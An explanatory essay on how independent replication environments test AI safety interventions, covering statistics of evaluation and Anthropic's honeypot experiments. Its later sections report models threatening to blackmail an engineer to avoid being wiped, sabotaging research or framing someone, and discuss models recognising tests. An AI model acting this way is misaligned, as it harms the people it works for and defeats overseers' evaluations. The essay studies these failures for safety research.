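# Independent replication environments as tests of AI safety interventions

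## What is being tested, and what makes a test independent

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text, and companies now use them to answer questions, write software and do office work with little supervision. Some of what they do is harmful, such as misleading a user, helping with a crime or breaking a rule to finish a job. Developers try to reduce harmful behaviour with safety interventions, which are changes to a model's training or to the system around it. They test the model before and after an intervention to see whether it worked, but the people who devised the intervention often chose or built the test too. An independent replication environment is a further test that other people build and the developer cannot practise on. The same improvement should appear again in this test.

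In a hypothetical test, a team has its model act as an office assistant that reads a sales ledger and fills in a quarterly report. Sales have missed the target, and in 12 runs out of 100 the model changes figures in the report so that the target appears met. The team trains the model further and repeats the test, and the model now changes the figures in 2 runs out of 100. The drop could mean that the model has become more honest in general, that it has learned to leave spreadsheets alone but would still lie about the same sales in an email, or that it has learned to recognize this particular test.

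It helps to write the claim down exactly. Call the model before the extra training M₀, the model after it M₁, and the test E. Let r(M, E) be the share of runs in which model M misbehaves in E. The gain is then

g(E) = r(M₀, E) − r(M₁, E),

which in the example is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. The team has measured g in one environment, while most readers care about g wherever people will use the model. The formula also shows that a low rate is not yet a gain. A tester who takes only M₁ to a new environment and sees it misbehave in 5% of runs has learned nothing about the training until M₀ has gone through the same environment.

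### What an intervention changes

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge and varied body of text, then post-train it on a much smaller and narrower set. In supervised fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, they show the model requests paired with good answers and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until it answers similarly. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent.

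Developers can also train a model on synthetic documents, which are texts a language model has written for training, such as an essay on how a well-behaved AI acts. The model learns from them much as it learned from its pretraining text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combines such documents with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some developers place the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition in which the data are more specialised than in pretraining but still mixed with general text, and the amount of data falls between those used in pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition, so two papers that report "midtraining" may describe rather different procedures. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model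 Spec Midtraining*, used this stage for synthetic documents about the model's "spec", the developer's written account of how the model should behave.

Other interventions don't change the model's parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists product-level safety filters alongside fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training-data filtering. A tester who calls the model directly will measure no gain from such a filter, while one who goes through the product will measure the combined effect of the filter and the training.

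If the office team fine-tunes its model on 500 honestly completed sales reports, its own sales-report test closely resembles the training data. A test is out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training examples, as a conversation with a hospital patient would here. A ten-point drop in dishonesty on the hospital test would be stronger evidence of general honesty than the same drop on the sales-report test.

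### The parts of an evaluation environment

An evaluation environment is everything that produces a test result: the tasks, prompts, tools, surrounding software and scoring method. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule. It may specify only some parts of the environment and leave the rest to whoever runs it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the main terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. Testers need many trials because output varies from run to run. The transcript is the full record of a trial, and a grader is the logic that scores it. The scaffold is the software around the model that breaks up tasks, supplies tools and passes messages. Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

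We now return to the office assistant and freeze the model at M₀, which altered the figures in 12 of 100 runs. This number and those that follow are invented.

If the model has to complete a log of fire-alarm inspections instead of a sales report, the count might fall to 3, perhaps because the model's training text contained so many warnings about faked safety records. Keeping the sales report but editing the prompt could also change the count. For example, if the original instructions mention that the branch will close if it misses its target, deleting that sentence might lower the count to 4.

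The model's tools limit what can go wrong. With read-only access to the report, the model cannot alter a figure, so the count is 0 whatever it would otherwise have done. An email account would give it new ways to mislead people that the original test could not detect. A different scaffold might split the job between several calls to the same model. If one call receives the company's rules on accurate reporting and another fills in the figures without them, the count rises to 25.

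Scoring is the last part. Suppose the team began with a short script that compares the report with the ledger. It could instead use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers or actions. A judge with the whole transcript might also flag runs in which the figures are right but the covering note calls a bad quarter "in line with expectations", raising the count to 30. A judge that receives only the closing message would miss most of the silent changes and return a count of 5. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, since an assistant can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

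In this made-up example, one unchanged model has scored anywhere from 0 to 30. Gringras (2026) showed in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that question format, scaffold and scoring rule can all shift the measured safety scores of real models too.

Environments also differ in less visible ways. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety tests along six axes. Three are how realistic the surroundings are, what tools the model gets and how the testers score it. The fourth is the source of the pressure to misbehave. In the office, it is the incentive to meet a target, but it can also be a user who openly asks for fraud or a malicious instruction hidden in an email, and a model may misbehave under one kind of pressure but not another. The fifth is the unit of judgement, which may be a single forbidden action, the result of a whole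 task or a pattern across many scenarios. The sixth is whether testers measure usefulness alongside safety. If they count only altered figures, a model that refuses to fill in any report gets a perfect score.

### Degrees of separation from the developer

The smallest change to the developer's own test is to keep the environment and use different items. The office team writes 200 sales reports, consults 100 of them while training the model, and tests it on the other 100. This catches a model that has merely memorised particular ledgers, but little else, because the threat of closure, the tools and the scoring script stay the same.

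If the same team picks a different benchmark, it gets new tasks and usually new scoring. But the team knows what is in the benchmark, and it could run six and report only the four with good results. Pre-registration, which means publicly fixing hypotheses, methods and analysis before anyone sees the results, is a remedy for this selective reporting.

The company can also have another of its teams run the test. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, distinguishes development evaluations, used to improve the model, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the development team conducts for governance and review. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also had specialists outside the development team conduct human red-teaming, the deliberate search for weaknesses. But two teams in one company often share a written policy on what counts as harmful, and a gap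 in that policy will probably cause a gap in both teams' tests.

When another organisation builds the test environment, the testers and the developer no longer share an employer. But outside testers read the same papers as the developer and may well use the same judge model, so their environment is less independent than it might seem. If they simply run the developer's published test kit, a new operator is reusing the developer's environment.

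Observation of real use is furthest from any designed test, since nobody wrote the tasks. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that evaluations such as Petri, an automated audit in which one model probes another over many varied conversations and scores what it does, are only proxies for misalignment in the real world. Real use also largely avoids evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. But the company that runs the product usually holds the logs and decides what to count, so evidence from real use can be very realistic and still depend heavily on the developer.

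### Held-out, and built by others

An environment is held-out if nobody used it to develop, tune or select the intervention, and it is built by others if people other than the intervention's developers made it. An environment can have either property without the other.

Google's assurance evaluations are held-out and in-house. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes them as "arms-length" internal evaluations, run by staff separate from the development team to inform release decisions. These staff report high-level findings to the developers but withhold the individual prompts so that developers cannot fit the model to them. The findings still give developers some information about the test. If they hear "worse on medical questions" after every round and train on medical questions before the next, they are slowly tuning the model to the test.

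A public benchmark can stop being an independent test even if the developer had no part in writing it. Li, Fung and colleagues admitted to their main catalogue only benchmarks with published data, code or detailed methods. One of them, AgentHarm, consists of 110 basic tasks in which a user asks for something harmful, along with 104 synthetic tools. A developer can download it, train on similar tasks and check the score repeatedly. Even without such training, a team that makes twenty versions of an intervention and keeps the one with the best AgentHarm score has used the benchmark for selection, so that score is no longer a held-out result.

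Published tests can also leak into training data by accident, because much pretraining text comes from the public web. When a model has already seen the test questions, this is usually called contamination. Anthropic's experiments with synthetic documents mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had both finished pretraining before the company published the misbehaviour scenario it was testing.

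*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an arrangement at Google with both properties. Outside organisations bring confidential test prompts, and a secure computing environment hides those prompts from Google and the model's parameters from the evaluators. If outside evaluators have to give their prompts to the developer, the test stays held-out only as long as the developer keeps its word.

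A test can also be independent in who runs it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a standard for independent verification that a safety claim can meet in any of several ways: a separate team replicates it, third-party red-teamers attack it and produce a reportable record, or the original team releases a package designed for hostile checking and others demonstrably use it. The standard does not require a new environment, so another laboratory could meet it by rerunning the original office test and getting 12 and 2 again.

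### Repeating the test and testing the claim

Such a rerun is a direct replication, which repeats the same test as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same claim by different means, for instance with a hospital assistant that could hide a missed dose from a patient's record. Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023), in *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. A successful direct replication makes it very unlikely that the first result was a statistical accident, but it repeats any fault in the design, such as an error in the scoring script. A successful conceptual replication supports the claim without relying on the first experiment's assumptions, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the change of design may be the cause. Cross-environment replication, which tests the same claimed gain in a materially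 different evaluation environment, is closer to the conceptual end.

Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, found that some authors use "reproducibility" for a rerun with the original data and code and "replicability" for a study with new data, while others reverse the terms. In their scheme, the bare office rerun would count only as "external repeatability". It would become a reproduction if the second laboratory also checked that the first had implemented its experiment correctly. Even a direct replication would involve some deliberate change, such as a different dataset. When a paper reports that a safety result has "replicated", the reader therefore has to check what the team did.

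In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) think the division into direct and conceptual replication is at best irrelevant. No study repeats another exactly, because there are always differences in the units, treatments, outcomes and settings. In a test of a safety intervention, the units are the models, the treatment is the training, the outcomes are whatever the scorers count, and the settings are the tasks, prompts, tools and scaffold. Running M₀ and M₁ through a second environment varies only the outcomes and settings. It doesn't test whether the same training would work on a different model, which requires repeating the training.

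Nosek and Errington define a study as a replication if agreement with the earlier claim would raise confidence in it and disagreement would lower it. They argue that many so-called conceptual replications only test how far a finding generalises, because a failure would leave everyone as confident in the original claim as before. Suppose the office team claims that its training makes the model honest about figures in sales reports. A failure in the hospital would not count against that claim, but it would count against the broader claim that the training makes the model honest. Nosek and Errington want researchers to commit to whether a failure would count against the claim before the results are in, because afterwards a team can always dismiss an unwelcome failure as a test of something else.

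## What passing or failing a second test proves

Suppose a second laboratory builds the hospital assistant test, in which a model could hide a missed dose from a patient's record. The laboratory borrows the office team's original and retrained models and runs each 100 times. The original model hides the dose in 11 runs and the retrained model in 10, whereas in the office team's own test the count fell from 12 to 2. Readers who accept these numbers can still disagree about whether the gain counts, because there are at least three reasonable rules for deciding.

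Under the strict rule, a gain counts only if it survives an independent held-out environment, so this gain doesn't count. Under the weighting rule, the hospital test is one piece of evidence, which readers weigh by its quality. Under the matching rule, a test has to be as broad as the claim, so the hospital result counts only against a claim about honesty in general.

### The case for each rule

Most AI research tries to show that a model can do something, and a few successes are usually enough. Safety research has to show that a model won't do something, even in situations nobody has tried, and the model may behave better when it detects a test. Navaie therefore treats safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe tests. They remain "strictly provisional" until people trying to break them have failed. An unchallenged claim is a potential single point of failure, because false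 confidence in a model's safety could be catastrophic. Navaie doesn't expect any finite set of tests to prove a general-purpose model safe, since nobody can list all the inputs it might receive. Clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient either, but they still make claims about a drug easier to check and contest.

Hostile checking doesn't require a new environment, but the strict rule has the further advantage of committing everyone in advance to how they will interpret a failure, as Nosek and Errington recommend.

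The weighting rule allows for the possibility that the second environment is flawed. If the hospital laboratory's model judge misreads patient charts, a real improvement can fail the test, and the strict rule would then reject it. If the judge is too lenient, the same rule would accept training that does nothing. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, argue that no replication is ever conclusive, but that a replication can be informative without being conclusive. On this view, a well-run internal experiment is useful evidence even before an outsider repeats it, and a poor fifth test is not a good reason to disregard four good ones.

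One argument for the matching rule is that a company that uses the assistant only for sales reports has little reason to care how it handles medical records. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the more general point that, with appropriate sampling, benchmark scores support an inference about expected performance on the particular problem the benchmark represents, and that any more substantial inference needs additional assumptions. Few are needed to conclude that the model now alters fewer figures in similar reports, but concluding that it is now honest requires assuming that one tendency produces both false sales figures and false medical records. A test in a different setting is a way to check that assumption.

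Navaie also varies the burden of proof, but according to a claim's stakes rather than its breadth. In exploratory work, researchers mainly have to label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and record their uncertainties. To claim that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, they need a red-team report and either adversarial verification or independent replication. The full code applies when somebody uses the claim to justify deployment. Even a very narrow claim can have high stakes, since an error in "This filter blocks instructions for making one particular nerve agent" could kill many people.

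### Falsification and severe tests

The strict rule owes a lot to the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that evidence in favour of almost any theory is easy to find, so a success should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that might have turned out false. For example, Einstein's theory of relativity implied that massive bodies deflect light, which was very improbable under the physics of the time, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 confirmed it. A theory that survives such tests is "corroborated", and scientists may keep it until it fails or a better one replaces it. Popper also wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, similarly requires developers to state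 which results could have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they had pre-registered that interpretation.

Popper relied on an asymmetry between proof and disproof. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Likewise, a single bad run would refute the claim that a model never falsifies records. But claims of safety gains are usually about rates. The retrained office model still altered the figures in 2 runs out of 100, and those 2 runs don't refute the improvement. A test that could falsify a safety gain therefore has to be probabilistic.

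According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably not have passed the test so well had it been false. The probability in the second condition is the severity of the test. It measures how thoroughly the test has probed the claim, not how probable the claim is.

The severity of the office test depends on the claim. If the training had no effect, chance would rarely produce a fall from 12 to 2, so the team has tested "the model alters sales figures less often" fairly severely. On Mayo's account, the same result gives almost no support to "the model is more honest in general", because the count would still have fallen from 12 to 2 if that claim were false and the model had only learned to leave spreadsheets alone.

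This is a good argument for a second environment, and also for the matching rule, since how severe a test is depends on the claim. But an outside environment isn't necessarily a severe test. If the hospital assistant also kept its records in a spreadsheet, a model that had only learned to leave spreadsheets alone could pass there too.

### What a failed test refutes

In its simplest form, the reasoning behind falsification is that if the claim is true, we should see a certain result; we don't see it; so the claim is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed that scientists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also rely on auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how their instruments work. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem. If T is the claim, A₁ to A₃ are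 the auxiliary assumptions and O is the predicted result, then

if T and A₁ and A₂ and A₃, then O;
not O;
therefore not T, or not A₁, or not A₂, or not A₃.

Interpreting a second laboratory's test of a safety intervention requires three assumptions. The first is that the environment measures the right thing. This would be false if, for example, the judge counted a medication dose as hidden whenever the model reported it in a covering note instead of the chart. The second is that the laboratory implemented the method faithfully. A laboratory that works from a short published description may use fewer training documents or mix them with different data. The third is that the model is comparable to the original one. A model already trained heavily for honesty may have little room to improve.

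A failure is easier to interpret when the second laboratory receives the original models, because fewer of these assumptions are in doubt. In the hospital example, it borrowed the office team's two models and didn't have to repeat the training, so A₂ and A₃ are hardly in doubt. If the second laboratory has to train its own model, a failure could mean that any of the three assumptions is false, as with one laboratory's attempt to reproduce the benefits of alignment midtraining, which uses documents about well-behaved AI.

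Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts two cases from astronomy. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an eighth planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later provided a satisfactory explanation of the orbit.

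Nosek and Errington give an example from physiology. Otto Loewi showed in an experiment on frogs that nerves signal chemically, but later attempts to replicate it failed, including his own. The season explained the failures, because Loewi had first used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond differently to the chemical involved. Nosek and Errington also describe cases where a finding keeps failing and its supporters keep narrowing the claim until it no longer predicts anything. This is the main danger of the matching rule. After the hospital result, the office team can say that it only ever meant sales reports, and after a failure on sales reports it can say that it meant quarterly ones.

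Neptune was a good excuse because astronomers could look for it with a telescope. If the office team blames the hospital judge, people can likewise check by reading the 200 transcripts. If those readers agree with the judge, the excuse has failed too. An excuse that can't be checked deserves much less patience.

St Quinton and Trafimow (2025), in *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices*, add that false auxiliary assumptions can produce successes too. Suppose both laboratories use a judge that never reads emails, and the training has moved the model's lies from documents into emails. Both laboratories will find a gain, but their agreement will be very little evidence that the model lies less. St Quinton and Trafimow recommend that researchers list their auxiliary assumptions before collecting data, so that critics can see which ones were considered.

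This also means that a replication doesn't have to copy the original instruments. Earp and Trafimow discuss a psychology experiment on walking speed in which the original researchers timed people with stopwatches and the replicators used laser beams. They think the change made the replication more valid because it relied on a better assumption about measurement. Similarly, a hospital laboratory that replaces a crude scoring script with a carefully checked judge has a stronger case against the original result if the gain disappears.

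### How far one failure should lower belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lets us put numbers on the weighting rule. A reader has seen the office result and thinks it equally likely that the training works in general or that it doesn't, so the prior probability that it works is 0.5. Suppose that interventions which really work pass the hospital test 80% of the time and useless ones pass it 20% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the training works is

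(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

Now suppose the hospital test is much worse, so that working interventions pass 55% of the time and useless ones 45%. After a failure, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.45.

Both cases would get the headline "gain fails to replicate", but the reader should become quite doubtful about the gain in one case and learns almost nothing from the other.

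Repeated failures are easier to follow as odds. Earp and Trafimow start with the odds that a finding is true and multiply them by a ratio for each failed replication. The ratio is the probability of failing if the finding is true divided by the probability of failing if it is false. The better the replication, the further this ratio falls below 1. They imagine an admirer of the original researcher who starts at 50 to 1 in favour. A failure with a ratio of 0.5 reduces the odds to 25, and another with a ratio of 0.8 reduces them to 20. After ten failures of varying quality the odds are 0.54, and even the admirer should think the finding is probably false. In our example the good hospital test has a ratio of 0.25 and the poor one about 0.82, so it takes seven failures on the poor test to match one on the good test. This assumes that the seven tests fail independently, and if they share a faulty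 judge, the later failures add very little evidence.

It is hard to find out whether a test is of the 80/20 kind or the 55/45 kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the equivalent point about red-teaming. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but also from 90% of acceptable ones, its result is no evidence about which kind of model the testers have. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability in question, and adds that developers often build such models but almost never report how the procedure performs on them.

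The rate at which useless interventions pass also needs a control. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how researchers in other fields use placebos and negative controls to check for an effect where there should be none. A hospital laboratory could do something similar by giving the original model extra training on irrelevant material, such as recipes, and checking whether it appears to improve. If it often does, a pass in this environment is poor evidence that an intervention works.

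Mayo has deeper objections to this use of the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. It ignores how the researchers got the data, so a team that tried twenty variants of its training can report the same figure as a team that tried one. She also objects that the two hypotheses may not cover all the possibilities. Seeing one white swan is infinitely better evidence for "90% of swans are white" than for "all swans are black", but it hardly shows that the figure is 90%. The example above has this weakness because "works" and "useless" leave out training that works only in spreadsheets and training that teaches the model to recognise tests. The calculation would need to include these possibilities, with an estimate of how each kind of training would perform in the new environment. A model that recognises tests might well pass nearly all of them.

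Separating belief from action resolves part of the dispute between the strict rule and the weighting rule. Kaur derives a threshold from how bad each error would be: if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release it only when the odds that it is safe are at least L to 1. Suppose that relying on useless training would be 100 times as bad as waiting. From even odds, a pass on the 80/20 test raises the odds to 4 to 1, and further independent passes raise them to 16, 64 and 256 to 1, so the developer needs four passes. If the mistake would be only three times as bad as the delay, one pass is enough. When the stakes are high, a reader who weighs evidence carefully will behave much like a follower of the strict rule, and may ask for more than one independent environment.

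### When a gain vanishes because the test is too small

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. If the true rates of misbehaviour before and after the intervention are p₀ and p₁, the usual normal approximation for the number of runs needed with each model is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

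where 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% power and the conventional two-sided 5% threshold for statistical significance. For a fall from 12% to 2%, the formula gives about 98 runs per arm (that is, for each of the two models), so the office team's 100 runs were just enough.

Now suppose the model misbehaves less often in the hospital scenario, and training reduces the true rate from 5% to 1%. The laboratory needs about 280 runs per arm to detect the improvement. If the rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, it needs about 2,900. The training removes four-fifths of the misbehaviour in both cases, but the improvement is much harder to detect in the second because the original model rarely misbehaves, a problem known as a floor effect. With 100 runs per arm and true rates of 0.5% and 0.1%, there is a better than even chance that neither model misbehaves. The laboratory would then report no difference,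 even though the training had worked as well as its developers said.

A failed test is weaker evidence against an intervention when the test has low power. Suppose a "pass" means a statistically significant fall, which useless training achieves about 2.5% of the time. At 80% power, a failure lowers the probability that the training works from 0.5 to about 0.17. If the laboratory looks for the fall from 5% to 1% with only 100 runs per arm, the test's power is a little under 40%, and a failure lowers that probability only to about 0.39.

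One safety probe in *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models that train on their own output, consisted of 50 requests on subjects such as fraud, violence and self-harm. The researchers sampled each request four times, for 200 observations per version of the model. The smallest change that the probe could detect with 80% power was about 11 percentage points, and the change in question was about 10. The paper calls the outcome a "phantom safety result". The 200 observations carried less information than answers to 200 different requests would have, because four answers to the same request tend to resemble one another.

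Mayo's condition applies to negative conclusions too. A test gives good evidence that a gain is absent only if it would probably have found the gain if it existed. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, makes the corresponding point about p-values, which can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour. For the hospital result of 11 against 10, a 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9.5 percentage points to a rise of about 7.5. The result therefore narrowly rules out a gain of ten points, the size the office team found, but not a gain of five. In an equivalence test, the testers decide in advance on the smallest gain that would matter, perhaps three points, and conclude that the gain is absent only if the data rule out a gain of that size or larger. The hospital data don't rule out a gain of three points, so they don't support that conclusion.

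Developers can also exploit small samples to hide an intervention's side effects. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise large replication projects for counting a replication as a success when neither it nor the original study found a significant effect. Anyone can achieve this by making both studies small enough. Safety papers often need to show that an intervention has no bad side effects, such as making the model less useful, and two tiny tests that both find "no significant loss" would establish very little.

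### What a clean pass says about rare harms

So far the question has been whether misbehaviour fell. Sometimes the retrained model passes the second test without misbehaving at all, and it is tempting to conclude that it is safe. If a model causes harm in a proportion p of independent trials, the probability that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. At a harm rate of 1%, it falls below 5% after 299 clean trials. Kaur arranges such figures in a ladder, in which stronger claims and rarer harms require more trials:

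| Harm rate | Clean trials for under 5% false certification | Clean trials to shift the odds tenfold | Clean trials to shift the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last two columns compare the harm rate in the row with a rate half as large, and give the number of clean trials that would move the odds that far towards the lower rate. Of the eight public test suites in Kaur's audit, seven have more than 299 items, enough to certify against a 1% harm rate at the 5% standard. The largest has 2,100, which is too few to certify against a rate of 1 in 1,000. A clean result still sets an upper limit on the harm rate, which developers could report instead of "no harmful outputs observed". For example, zero harms in 520 trials means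 with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.57%.

Showing that an intervention has reduced a rare harm takes far more runs than certifying one model. By Kaur's calculation, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 runs per arm, compared with the 299 clean runs needed to certify that a model's harm rate is below 1%. A second laboratory may therefore be able to show that the retrained model's harm rate is low, but not that the training lowered it.

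The ladder assumes independent trials, but test items often come in families of similar prompts. With 25 prompts in each family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between responses within a family, Kaur estimates that the prompts carry about 29% as much information as independent ones. Roughly, this means that more than 1,000 trials would be needed instead of 299. Repeating the same prompts a few times doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each prompt three times, as ordinary benchmarks might, and found no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. The failures were concentrated in a small group of prompts. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in ten will still produce no harmful answers in three samples about 73% of the time.

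A larger sample can't make up for the wrong kind of trial. Three thousand clean runs of the hospital assistant put an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour in that setting, but not elsewhere without some further assumption. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble the requests of real attackers.

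Better elicitation can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, using a red-team campaign that draws out the harm from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign finds no harm, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the model's last reply. For harms so rare that even 100,000 prompts would provide little evidence, Kaur advises making the safety case with other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

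## Experiments inside one laboratory: gains that transferred and gains that did not

In three studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic improved a model on one set of tests and then tried the model, or the training method, on a second set. Each team had the original models, data and code, so if a gain disappeared, a faulty copy of the method is unlikely to be the reason. The weakness of such experiments is that the researchers who hoped for the gain also chose the second set of tests.

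### Training close to the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) addresses a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models and in other companies' models. In certain fictional dilemmas, the models did something seriously harmful to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. In one scenario, the model handles an organisation's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the wipe. Two other scenarios tempt it to sabotage research or to frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because they offer the model an attractive way to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three scenarios.

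The team attributed the fault mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, without the tools that a model has in the honeypots. The team thinks that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. This explanation fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the research-sabotage scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

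The team had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios closely resembling those in the test, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15%.

Better-reasoned responses helped far more. The team generated them by adding an instruction, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones had often simply declined to misbehave. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data, from about 29 million to 85 million tokens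 (words or pieces of words), cut it to about 1%.

On the honeypots, then, the gain was about 21 percentage points. On held-out automated audits, training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues think this can be worse than wasted effort. Before the training, a high honeypot rate was a sign of a broader fault in the model. Afterwards the rate is close to zero but the broader fault is not much reduced, so a developer who relies on the honeypots can no longer detect it.

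They still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safety training). Under the matching rule, testing that one wording would be enough. They judged the honeypots to be a sample from a much wider problem, so a fall from 22% to 1% did not satisfy them. The developer has to decide how wide the fault is, but can't determine that from the score on the original test.

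Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic honeypots. In situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had no honeypot training of this kind. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

### Training on a different kind of problem

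The training data that worked best, which the team calls the "difficult advice" dataset, had no honeypots. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automatic defences that can act without human approval. The model declines to name a figure, says the choice belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and helps the architect think it through.

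Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. It had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 and models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot sets.

Most of the gain in this experiment came from what the responses said, rather than from how much the training conversations differed from the test. To make the dataset, Claude drafted a response to each user, then rewrote it to agree more closely with the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. When the team skipped the rewriting, the honeypot rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%, even though the conversations were just as different from the honeypots as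 before.

The honeypots were not a fully held-out test of this dataset, because the team used them to compare many versions of the training data. The procedure for writing the dilemmas also began with a summary of the worrying behaviour, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The audit result is therefore better evidence that the training worked in general, although it comes from one comparison on an assessment that Anthropic had since revised.

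Synthetic documents resembled the honeypots even less. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the team trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution, fine-tuned it further, and then applied reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it still did better than a model trained without the documents, both on the honeypots and on a lighter version of the automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may get different results because of undocumented details, and they call for replication across laboratories.

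Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about this kind of training, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But it comes from a team inside the company that investigates why Claude models misbehave, and it was written seven months after the more hopeful results.

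### Weak teachers and strong students

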